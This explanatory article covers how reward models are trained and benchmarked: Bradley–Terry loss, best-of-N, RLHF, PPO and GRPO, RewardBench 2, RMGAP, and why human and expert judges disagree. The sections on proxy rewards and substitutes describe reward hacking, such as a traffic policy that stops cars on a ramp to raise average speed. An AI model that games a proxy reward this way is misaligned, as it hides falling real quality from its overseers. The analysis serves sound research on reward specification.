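# Under-specified reward models and why accurate rewards are scarce for real-world tasks

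## How a reward model is trained and used

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, meant to track how good the response is. Developers use these numbers to train a language model further or to pick the best of several answers it has produced. The number is seldom exact, because for most tasks nobody can supply a fully correct score. The reward model's training data also leave much of the score undetermined, which is why researchers call many reward models under-specified.

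Developers train reward models because most work, unlike a game, does not come with a score. Atari games have points and board games have a winner, but answering emails or running a business has no such measure, and the objective is available only through the intentions of the person who wants the job done. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) drew this contrast and proposed learning a reward function from a user's feedback, then training an agent on it by reinforcement learning, a family of methods that shift a system's behaviour towards whatever earned a higher score. The proposal assumes that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that people often find it easier to judge an outcome than to produce it.

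### From one comparison to a score

In a prompt from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a user has to give a presentation tomorrow and is panicking. Response A sympathises, suggests one quick practice run and tells the user to rest. Response B is shorter and tells the user that they will be fine and should stop overthinking. A human labeller picks A but gives no scores or reasons, so the training record contains only the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one.

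OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models using records of this kind, and its method became standard. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. Ranking nine responses produces 36 pairwise comparisons, but these are far from independent. When the researchers shuffled the comparisons together and treated them as separate data points, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they began processing all the comparisons from one prompt together.

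The step from choices to scores uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden strength, and that a person's choice is a noisy reading of the two strengths. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores, then

P(labeller picks A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any difference to a probability between 0 and 1. A probability suits the data better than a definite answer because people disagree. For example, the InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

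The reward model itself is usually a language model with a changed ending. Developers remove the layer that would predict the next word and put in its place a small layer that outputs a single number. Training then minimises a loss, which for each comparison is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose that the half-trained model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, the model's probability for the labeller's actual choice is 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. Other differences would give these values (with natural logarithms, as throughout):

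| Score of A minus score of B | Probability that the labeller picks A | Loss when the labeller picks A |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.13 |

Each training step changes the network's parameters slightly to raise the score of the response the labeller preferred relative to the other. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the score difference equals one minus the probability the model assigns to the labeller's choice, so it is 0.31 at a difference of 0.8 and 0.12 at a difference of 2.0. Pairs that the model already confidently orders as the labeller did therefore have little further influence.

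The formula uses only the difference between two responses' scores. Scores of 5.0 and 4.2 fit the labeller's choice exactly as well as 1.2 and 0.4, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting all scores so that responses written by their labellers averaged zero.

### Best-of-N selection

The language model that writes the responses is called the policy. Formally, it is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The simplest way to use a finished reward model is best-of-N selection, which involves no further training. The developer draws N responses from the policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. Developers can also fine-tune the policy on the responses they keep, which is called rejection sampling.

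Selection changes the distribution of responses a user sees. This change is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between a response's new and old probabilities, taken over responses from the new distribution. For best-of-N, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) quotes an upper bound of log N − (N − 1)/N. The bound is about 1.8 for 16 samples and 3.2 for 64, so quadrupling the number of samples less than doubles it. The paper adds that best-of-N tends to beat more elaborate methods as long as the permitted change is small. However, best-of-N requires N generations for every answer, for as long as the system is in use.

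### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning pays its cost once, by changing the policy itself. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a policy that developers have already fine-tuned on good example responses, and looks for the policy that maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy).

The second term is the KL penalty, and the coefficient β sets its strength. For example, if β is 0.1 and a response has become 20 times as probable as it was under the starting policy, the penalty is 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3, which reduces a reward of 2.0 to 1.7. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the starting policy to get a higher score.

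One reason to penalize the policy for moving away from its starting point is that the reward model has been trained on only a limited range of text. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy's output from straying far from the reward model's training samples. This protects only partly against bad rewards. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the penalty does not correct the reward model's errors, and that staying near the starting policy does not guarantee staying near the training data, because the human comparisons often concern responses from a different model. The penalty also discourages every departure from the starting policy, including those that would be real improvements.

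The method worked well enough to become standard. In 2022 labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

### How PPO and GRPO turn scores into updates

Developers commonly use policy-gradient methods to turn a response's score into a change in the language model's billions of parameters. These methods take the direction in parameter space that would make the response more probable and multiply it by a number that expresses how good the response was. That number is normally the advantage, which is how much better the response scored than expected. The update makes the response more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

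Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, gets its expectation from an additional network, the value model, which learns to predict the reward still to come. PPO also clips the update to keep a single batch of responses from changing the policy too much. The policy emits text in small units called tokens, and once a token's probability has moved by more than a set ratio in the favoured direction, moving it further doesn't increase the training objective. The value model is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds substantially to the memory and compute needed for training.

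Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the value model. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The trainer samples a group of G responses to the same prompt, scores them all, and compares each with the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here Aᵢ is the advantage of response i, rᵢ is its reward, and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four replies to the panicking speaker score 2, 1, 1 and 0, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training then makes the best reply more likely and the worst less likely, and leaves the other two roughly unchanged. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping, and the original version also keeps a KL penalty but applies it directly in the objective instead of subtracting it from each reward. The DeepSeek team sampled 64 responses per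 question, scored them with a learned reward model, and used a KL coefficient of 0.04.

Adding a constant to every score in the group does not change the advantages this formula produces, which suits a Bradley–Terry model, whose scores have no natural zero. When all responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt; *RePO* (2025) notes that this happens especially when tasks are too easy or too hard. Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, two responses that score 0.50 and 0.52 receive advantages of −1 and 1, just as they would if they had scored 0 and 1. A trivial error in the reward model can therefore decide which response the trainer reinforces when the scores in a group are nearly tied.

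### Where the scores come from

PPO and GRPO do not require the rewards to come from a Bradley–Terry model. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) observes that the main training paradigms differ chiefly in what the reward means and much less in the structure of the algorithm. Widely used sources of reward in 2025 and 2026 included learned scalar models of the kind described so far, judge models and rubrics. To use a judge model, a developer prompts a general language model with instructions on how to assess a response and takes its verdict as the reward. A rubric gives such a judge a written list of criteria, often weighted, to check one at a time.

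A program computes verifiable rewards. In mathematics, the reward is usually 1 if the final answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). For code, the program can run a set of unit tests. Some teams drop the KL penalty when they use verifiable rewards, as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does in a run with a rule-based checker. This is understandable because a fixed rule has no training data for the policy to stray from. But such rules cover only some tasks. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), which trains a model to grade essays and comment on them, argues that no single yes-or-no rule can determine the quality of feedback, and that human preferences can handle open-ended text but are highly subjective.

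One training run often combines several sources of reward. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses GRPO to train a model that writes research reports. The reward combines a rubric score, which carries the largest weight, with separate scores for format, citation quality and tool use. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, reports a case in which verifiable rewards for closed problems and rubric rewards for open questions worked better together than either did alone. Even where a program can check the answer, a developer may care about more than correctness. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists style, consistency and length among the other qualities one might reward, and notes that easy verification does not determine what to reward or by how much.

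### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

The ground-truth reward is the score a response would get if someone judged it exactly by what the developer wants. A proxy reward is any score that developers optimise in its place, whether it comes from a trained network, hand-written rules or a judge model. A score for matching the correct final answer is also a proxy if the developer wants sound reasoning too, because faulty reasoning can reach the right answer.

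Reward hacking occurs when the proxy reward rises while the ground-truth reward stays flat or falls. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a household robot. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each, but the instruction rewards only cleaning the attic. A robot that cleans the bedroom and kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 and a ground-truth reward of 2. If training moves it to cleaning the attic alone, the proxy reward rises to 1 while the ground-truth reward falls to 1. The robot has not malfunctioned, but anyone tracking only the proxy reward would mistake the change for an improvement.

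Leaving something out does not always do this harm. If the instruction rewards the attic and the bedroom and omits only the kitchen, no change that raises the proxy can lower the ground truth. Skalse and colleagues offer the rough intuition that omissions are tolerable as long as everything omitted matters less in total than any one thing the instruction includes. It is hard to be confident of that for a piece of writing, because the list of things that might matter has no obvious end.

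Definitions of reward hacking differ in how much they cover. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) applies the term only when optimising the proxy leaves a policy with less ground-truth reward than it started with. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which both rewards rise together at first, then the ground-truth reward falls while the proxy keeps rising. A broader definition counts such a run as reward hacking once the ground-truth reward starts falling, even if training stops while it is still above its starting level. This makes the broader definition more useful for deciding when to stop training.

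The robot's owner can fix the instruction by naming all three rooms, but nobody has a complete list of what makes a good reply to a panicking speaker. This raises the question of why accurate rewards are so scarce for ordinary tasks. The preference data can also be ambiguous. The labeller's choice of response A fits both a reward model that scores warmth and one that scores only length, and both can have the same Bradley–Terry loss on that pair. Developers usually have several scores, each imperfect in its own way, so they also need to know how to use them together.

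## What accuracy means and what benchmarks measure

Researchers usually test a reward model on prompts that each come with one response marked as right and one or more marked as wrong. Ranking accuracy is the share of prompts for which the model gives the right response the highest score. It depends heavily on who built the benchmark and how. For example, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scores about 84% on one benchmark and 47% on another, although guessing would score about 25% on both.

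### Pairwise and best-of-N accuracy

The simplest test uses pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected. *RewardBench*, which the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence released in 2024, counts a win whenever the chosen response gets the higher reward. Pairwise accuracy is the share of wins, and random guessing gives 50%.

Best-of-N accuracy is the share of prompts for which the reward model scores the right response above all N − 1 wrong ones. Random guessing among four responses gives 25%. The measure resembles best-of-N selection, but in selection all the responses come from one policy, and several may be good.

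If a reward model ranks the right response above a rival in 70% of pairs, and its errors against three rivals are independent, it ranks the right response above all three 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34% of the time. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward-model configurations, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the highest pairwise accuracy, at 69.97%. Its best-of-four accuracy, the share of cases in which it ranked the right response above all three rivals, was 49.16%. This is well above 34%, so its errors are not independent but cluster in the same cases. In the remaining cases, an average of 1.8 of the three rivals scored at least as high as the right response.

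Some clustering is unavoidable because the three comparisons share one response. If the right response gets too low a score, it tends to score below several of the others at once. Three independent coin flips all come up heads 12.5% of the time, but a random ranking of four responses puts the right one first 25% of the time. RM-Mistral-7B, one of the models Zhou and Li tested, performed almost the same as random ranking, with 50.01% pairwise accuracy and 25.15% best-of-four accuracy. In principle, 70% pairwise accuracy is compatible with any best-of-four accuracy from 10% to 70%, so a developer who plans to pick from several candidates needs to measure best-of-four accuracy directly.

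### Calibration and score gaps

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose two reward models each order 70% of test pairs correctly, but the first always scores the two responses 0.85 apart and the second always scores them 4 apart. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.85 means a 70% chance that the labeller prefers the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 4 means a 98% chance. The first model is calibrated, meaning its probabilities match how often it is right, while the second is badly overconfident. Multiplying the second model's scores by a suitable constant would calibrate it without changing any ranking.

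Score gaps also matter in training, because advantages depend on them. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a small test of these gaps called Ties, which uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The Ties score depends partly on whether every right answer outscores every wrong one. It also depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring right answers.

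Suppose a reward model scores two correct answers, "red" and "green", at 3.0 and 1.0, and a wrong answer, "brown", at 0.5. Its ranking accuracy is perfect because both correct answers score above the wrong one, but "green" is 2.0 below "red" and only 0.5 above "brown". If GRPO sampled these three responses as a group, their mean reward would be 1.5, so "green" would have a negative advantage and training would make a correct answer less likely.

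### The design and results of RewardBench 2

The first RewardBench took prompts and responses from existing evaluations. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues took about 70% of the prompts from previously unreleased conversations between people and chatbots. They began with about 3,000 prompts, cut these to 1,865, and checked that none overlapped with twenty widely used evaluations. The responses came from 20 language models and, in some cases, from people. This variety matters because the team found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on.

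In every domain except Ties, each prompt has one right response and three wrong ones. The method for deciding which is right differs by domain. The table lists these methods with the scores of the top reward model in the paper and of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model the team used as a judge.

| Domain | Prompts | How the team established the right answer | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
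|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models agreed on which response was accurate | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | A program checked a constraint stated in the prompt | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Math | 183 | Majority vote over sampled answers, then a manual check | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | A language model applied written criteria, then a manual check | 96.7 | 88.1 |
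| Focus | 495 | Wrong responses answered altered versions of the prompt | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 102 | The team wrote the questions and checked the answers | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average of the six domains | 1,865 | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

Most models score lowest on precise instruction following. Each prompt in this domain adds a constraint to an ordinary question, such as a ban on the letter u. The same language model writes all four responses, so they are roughly equal in quality except that only one obeys the constraint. Only six of the 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list exceed 50% in this domain. It has so few prompts that sampling error alone gives the 66.3% in the table a margin of about 7 percentage points either way. Even so, it counts as much towards the average as Focus, which has three times as many prompts.

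Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. Part of this drop comes from the change from two responses to four, not from harder questions. A reward model that picks the better response in 90% of pairs would pick the best of four only 73% of the time if the comparisons were equally difficult and its errors were independent. The drop would be smaller if its errors clustered on the same questions.

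### RMGAP and the gap between 84% and 47%

A wrong response in RewardBench 2 is usually wrong for anyone who might have sent the prompt, because it contains a factual error or answers a different question. In RMGAP, from May 2026, the best response depends on the situation described in the prompt. For each starting prompt, language models wrote four responses that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then read all four and wrote a new prompt for each, describing a situation in which that response would fit best.

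In one set, all four responses define armed robbery. A short, formal definition suits a user preparing legal documents, and a long, casual explanation suits someone planning a safety workshop for teenagers. Zhou and Li checked the correctness of the mathematics and code and removed refusals from the safety questions. In most cases all four responses are therefore acceptable, and the right one depends on the prompt. The benchmark has 1,097 such sets, each with four prompts in three wordings, for a total of 13,164 prompts.

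Each response is the right answer to one of the four prompts and a wrong answer to the other three. A reward model that ranked the responses in the same order every time would therefore score exactly 25%, however sensible that order was. On RewardBench 2, a fixed sense of general quality earns much more than that. Four reward models appear in both papers' results:

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 average | RMGAP best-of-four | RMGAP pairwise |
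|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 46.6 | 68.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 49.2 | 70.0 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 73.9 | 45.3 | 67.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1 | 42.1 | 64.7 |

The first model scores 37.5 points lower on RMGAP than on RewardBench 2. The difference in what makes a response wrong explains this drop better than the different scoring of Ties, since the model's RewardBench 2 average without Ties is still 84.7. The model scores lowest on precise instruction following, which is the part of RewardBench 2 most like RMGAP because the responses are otherwise similar and a requirement in the prompt determines which is correct. RMGAP is harder still because its prompts imply the preferred style through a situation instead of stating a rule. The order of the models also changes, with the Llama-based Skywork model leading the Qwen-based one by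 almost 6 points on RewardBench 2 but trailing it by about 2.5 on RMGAP.

The lower figure, 47%, also has weaknesses. Language models wrote RMGAP's prompts and responses, other language models judged whether they matched, and people inspected a random 20% of the sets. Real users may disagree with the intended answer in some of the cases counted as the reward model's errors. All the prompts are in English. The figure is good evidence that this reward model often misses an implied preference about style, but it does not measure how often the model would be wrong about ordinary requests.

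### Preferences of individual users

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, April 2026) leaves the user's preference out of the prompt altogether. The benchmark starts with questions from real users, each with criteria that describe what that user wanted. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that followed the criteria and one that deliberately avoided them. The resulting 2,830 pairs cover arts and entertainment, lifestyle, and society and culture. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

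No model exceeded 76% in any of the three domains. The best, Gemini 3 Flash itself, scored between 72.4% and 75.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 67.3% and 73.6%, and GPT-5.1 between 65.5% and 70.9%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B averaged 68.5%, very close to its pairwise accuracy on RMGAP.

These scores are weak evidence of whether a model can apply a user's preferences, because the test leaves out the user's history by default. Without that history, a reward model can be right only where the user wants what most people want or where the chosen response is better in some general way, and both happen. Human raters gave the chosen responses about 4.9 to 5.0 out of five for factuality, relevance and helpfulness, and the rejected ones 4.3 to 4.7, a small but consistent difference. A simple classifier trained on part of the benchmark, and given only the frequencies of common function words,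 picked the chosen response 61% to 65% of the time.

When Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash the user's actual criteria, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%. They conclude that the preferences are clear and that reward models fail to infer them. The score is near-perfect partly because the same criteria were used to produce the two responses being judged, but it does show that missing information causes most of the errors. Supplying the user's past questions as raw text made general reward models less accurate. When a separate model first turned that history into a list of likely criteria, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the original score.

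### Frontier models as judges

Using a larger general model as the judge has not clearly solved the problem. On RMGAP, Qwen3-235B reached 49.27% best-of-four when Zhou and Li asked it to rank all four responses at once. This was the highest score in the test, but only 0.11 points above a specialised reward model with 8 billion parameters. The large judge was also much less stable, producing the same complete ranking for all three wordings of a prompt only 16% of the time, compared with 58% for the small model.

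The way a developer asks for a verdict affects the score as much as the choice of judge. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 46.75% when it ranked the four responses together, but 29.15% when it rated each one separately from 1 to 10. Judges often give several responses the same rating, and RMGAP counts a tie as an error. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 9.59% with separate ratings, below the 25% expected from guessing. RewardBench 2 gives partial credit for ties and reports each judge's score from whichever of the two methods worked better.

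For images, the closest equivalent is *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025), which has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: generating images, editing them, producing mixed text and images, and reasoning with images. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% to 80%, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 66% to 75%, and the older GPT-4o 59%. People scored above 90%. The best score on the earlier *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) was 72%, but that benchmark used different pairs, so the two results do not show a trend.

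Newer papers still report RewardBench 2 scores for text. In June, *Skill-RM* (2026) reported the same 84.1% as before for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 82.3% for a system that judges with written rubrics and 70.1% for RRM-32B, a reasoning reward model. Scores can be hard to compare across papers because some researchers alter the test. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out Ties and sets aside 100 prompts from each remaining domain to develop its method. Only 60 prompts are then left to test precise instruction following, where the leading models differ most.

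### How a benchmark can flatter a reward model

Reusing prompts from well-known evaluations can inflate a benchmark's scores, because a reward model may have been trained on those prompts or close copies. Reuse also undermines claims that a benchmark predicts how well a trained policy will perform. If the reward benchmark and the policy's evaluation share prompts, a correlation between their scores may not hold on new prompts. Malik and colleagues collected unseen prompts for this reason, but that does not by itself show that higher scores on their benchmark lead to better policies.

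Developers can also tune a reward model to a popular test. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench correlated less strongly for outside models than for models they had trained themselves, which they took as a sign that developers may have optimised for the first version. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the outside models also varied more in design. In the same paper, they tested the effect of training data in a controlled experiment, training reward models from one language model on two sets of preferences. The reward model trained on a set that its creators had curated to do well on existing benchmarks scored 93.7% on Focus and 62.9% on Factuality, while the other scored 71.3% and 74.3%. Their averages differed by only about 3 points, so a developer who looked only at the average would miss a large difference in what the two models had learned.

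Benchmark builders choose comparisons with clear answers, and this is the hardest problem to avoid. The pairs in the first *RewardBench* have a "subtle, but verifiable" reason for the preference, such as a bug or an incorrect fact. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the use of deliberately injected errors in RM-Bench, another common test. For the factuality questions in RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues discarded about 30% of the candidates because two language models disagreed about which response was accurate. They left subjective matters and underspecified requests out of the safety questions. They also found that reward models caught planted factual errors more easily than errors that language models had made naturally, and the final test contains both kinds. Choosing clear comparisons removes many of the cases where developers would most like to know how the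 reward model behaves.

A benchmark score means little unless the questions have clear answers. If a test uses raw human preferences, a reward model can lose points for disagreeing with one labeller when another would have agreed with it. InstructGPT's labellers, for example, agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a reward model that matched only 73% of their choices would have agreed with them about as often as another labeller did. Hu and colleagues kept only image pairs on which experts strongly agreed. People score above 90% on these pairs, so the labels are unlikely to explain why Gemini 3 Pro scores 10 or more points lower.

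This reply is right about what makes an error countable, and it justifies using such benchmarks to find faults. A reward model that prefers a false statement to a true one has a defect, whatever its users' tastes. But the reply does not show that a reward model scoring 84% would get 84% of everyday comparisons right, because the builders removed many doubtful comparisons from the benchmark.

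## Why real tasks rarely supply a correct reward

A developer who trains a model on real work needs a score for every response, and cannot drop comparisons with doubtful answers as benchmark builders can. Correct scores are scarce because qualified judges disagree, their time is expensive, and the result that matters often comes late or where they cannot see it. Developers therefore optimise something they can measure, which rarely matches exactly what they want.

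### How often judges agree

The InstructGPT labellers who had passed a screening test agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and a second group, which Ouyang and colleagues hired without the test, agreed 77% of the time. Specialists judging work in their own field agree about as often. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time. They agreed more on law and science than on the arts and daily life. Finance experts in *AgenticFinBench* (2026) agreed on 71% of answer pairs, although they could also declare a tie, which makes agreement harder. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) reports about 80% agreement on legal answers among annotators who followed a rubric.

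Physicians also disagree about what counts as a good response. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, each recording whether an AI system's response met one written criterion. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. They agreed on the rest, but much of that agreement could be chance. They marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, and two physicians answering at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. Such disagreement predates AI evaluation. The paper cites a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists reached 75% concordance overall and 48% on borderline cases.

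### The ceiling on measured accuracy

Disagreement limits how accurate a reward model can appear. Suppose that every comparison has one correct answer and that each labeller independently gets it wrong with probability e. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

P(agree) = (1 − e)² + e².

Agreement of 73% gives a labeller error rate e of about 0.16, so even a perfect reward model would match a labeller's choice only 84% of the time.

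Under the same assumptions, a reward model's true accuracy can be estimated from how often it matches noisy labels. If it is right with probability q, and its errors are independent of the labeller's, it matches the label with probability q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e. InstructGPT's reward models matched 72.4% of the choices of labellers whose data they were trained on, which gives a q of about 83%, close to a single labeller's 84%. They matched 69.6% of other labellers' choices, which gives a q of about 79%.

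The calculation treats every comparison as equally hard. Suppose instead that labellers always agree on 46% of comparisons and split evenly on the other 54%. They still agree 73% of the time, but no reward model can score above 73%, because it can match only half the labels on the evenly split comparisons. For any mixture of easy and hard comparisons, the highest possible score lies between the agreement rate and the figure from the formula.

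| Source | Judges | Agreement | Ceiling on matching one judge's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Screened labellers | 72.6% | 73–84% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Labellers hired without the test | 77.3% | 77–87% |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | Experts comparing research reports | 71.4% | 71–83% |
| *LegalRewardBench* | Annotators comparing legal answers | About 80% | 80–89% |

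The paper on research reports treats the 71.4% agreement rate as a practical upper bound. Its model reaches 65.7%, and the paper concludes that most of the remaining error comes from ambiguous comparisons. That conclusion follows only if the ceiling is at the bottom of the range above. If the comparisons were all equally hard, the ceiling would be 83% and the model could still improve by 17 points.

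A model can also match the experts' final verdict more often than the experts agree with one another. In *AgenticFinBench*, an automated score matched the verdict on 73.3% of pairs, while the experts agreed with each other on 71%. This is possible because a third expert settled disagreements, which makes the final verdict less noisy than one person's opinion. If three labellers each make independent errors 16% of the time, their majority vote is wrong only about 7% of the time.

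### When disagreement is not noise

Majority votes help when labellers share a view and make random mistakes, but much less when they want different things, and agreement rates alone do not distinguish the two cases. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) studied a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled every comparison. On the 2,885 comparisons where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Experts and crowdworkers may value different things, but random error could explain much of this disagreement. If all four people shared a view and each erred independently 16% of the time, the two groups would still choose opposite winners on about 7% of such comparisons.

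Borgohain and Mariathas attribute only 2.4% of the variation in physicians' HealthBench judgements to some physicians being stricter than others, 15.8% to the criterion, and the remaining 81.8% to neither. This remainder includes both physicians' differing views of particular cases and plain inconsistency, which the analysis cannot separate. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Fuller case descriptions might therefore reduce disagreement somewhat, although missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

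The clearest evidence that experts really disagree comes from psychiatry. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports on three certified psychiatrists who rated 360 AI responses to mental-health prompts. Although they used a shared rubric, their inter-rater reliability was between 0.09 and 0.30, and researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a wrong reward could do the most damage. Some consistently gave higher ratings than others, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, they described coherent but incompatible approaches, prioritizing safety, keeping the user engaged or cultural context.

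The three raters show that trained experts can disagree consistently and for reasons, though three are too few to estimate how often psychiatrists disagree in general. An average of their scores might match none of their views. More ratings from the same people would measure their disagreement more precisely but would not reduce it.

In such cases e is no longer an error rate, so the 84% ceiling loses its meaning. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that some labels reflect stable preferences, some reflect weak preferences that the question helps to form, and some reflect no preference. If people hold stable but different preferences, a reward model trained on everyone's pooled labels cannot be correct for every person, but one conditioned on whose preference it is predicting can exceed the ceiling.

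### The cost of expert labels

Experts are also slow. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise judgements of legal work. This took them about 242 hours, or nearly five minutes per judgement, excluding 56 judgements recorded as taking over half an hour. InstructGPT's reward-model dataset had about 33,000 prompts. At the lawyers' pace, one comparison per prompt would take about 2,650 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one lawyer. Using the majority vote of three lawyers for each comparison would triple the hours.

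Some annotation work never reaches the final dataset. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark that covers text, images and other media, removed 38% of its samples during quality control. It removed 23% because the written criteria were too vague or too specific, and 15% because annotators could not agree on the better output. At that rate, a team that wants 1,000 usable comparisons would need to start with about 1,600.

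Jafari and colleagues cite work in which about 1,000 carefully selected examples were enough to fine-tune a model for a specialised task, so a developer may not need tens of thousands of expert labels. A smaller dataset makes expert data affordable, but it also gives each expert more influence over the finished system. If the three psychiatrists had each labelled a third of such a dataset, the model would have learned different standards for similar cases.

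### Late and unseen outcomes

Judges usually score a response before anyone has acted on it. The labeller who picks a reply for the panicking speaker never learns how the presentation went. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked labellers whether outputs were potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the outputs. Instead they asked about things a labeller could see in the text, such as violent content or insults to a protected group.

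Jafari and colleagues point out that consequences in mental health unfold over months or years. The same reply may help one user and harm another because of circumstances the rater cannot observe. They argue this from the nature of clinical work rather than from measurements, since their experiment used synthetic prompts and had no patients to follow.

Waiting for the outcome would solve only part of the problem. GRPO needs scores for several responses to the same prompt, but the speaker acts on only one reply. The outcome is also a noisy measure of that reply's quality, since a speaker who received excellent advice may still do badly because the projector failed.

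### Three ways a substitute goes wrong

A video service that wants to improve its users' well-being may count clicks or hours watched instead, because well-being is hard to measure. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, cite research that attributes lower user satisfaction to YouTube's emphasis on watch time. They sort such substitutes into three kinds and test nine examples in simulations of traffic, a COVID response, blood-glucose control and an Atari game. In the traffic simulation, the ground-truth reward favours short commutes and low acceleration, a proxy for low carbon emissions.

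| Kind of proxy | How it differs from the goal | Traffic example | Proxies that led to a lower ground-truth reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | It includes the right considerations but gets their relative importance wrong | Too small a penalty for acceleration | 1 of 4 |
| Wrong ontology | It uses a different quantity to represent the same idea | Average speed in place of average commute time | 3 of 4 |
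| Wrong scope | It covers only part of the area or period that matters | Speed on highways only, which pushes congestion onto local streets | 1 of 1 |

In the simulation, the policy controlled cars that were trying to join a busy highway from a ramp. Average speed served as a proxy for commute time, since faster traffic normally means shorter journeys. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop on the ramp and never merge, which kept the average speed higher even though the passengers in the stopped cars never arrived. For example, if ten highway cars travel at 20 metres per second while one car waits on the ramp, the average speed is 18.2. If that car merges and all eleven slow to 16, the average drops to 16.

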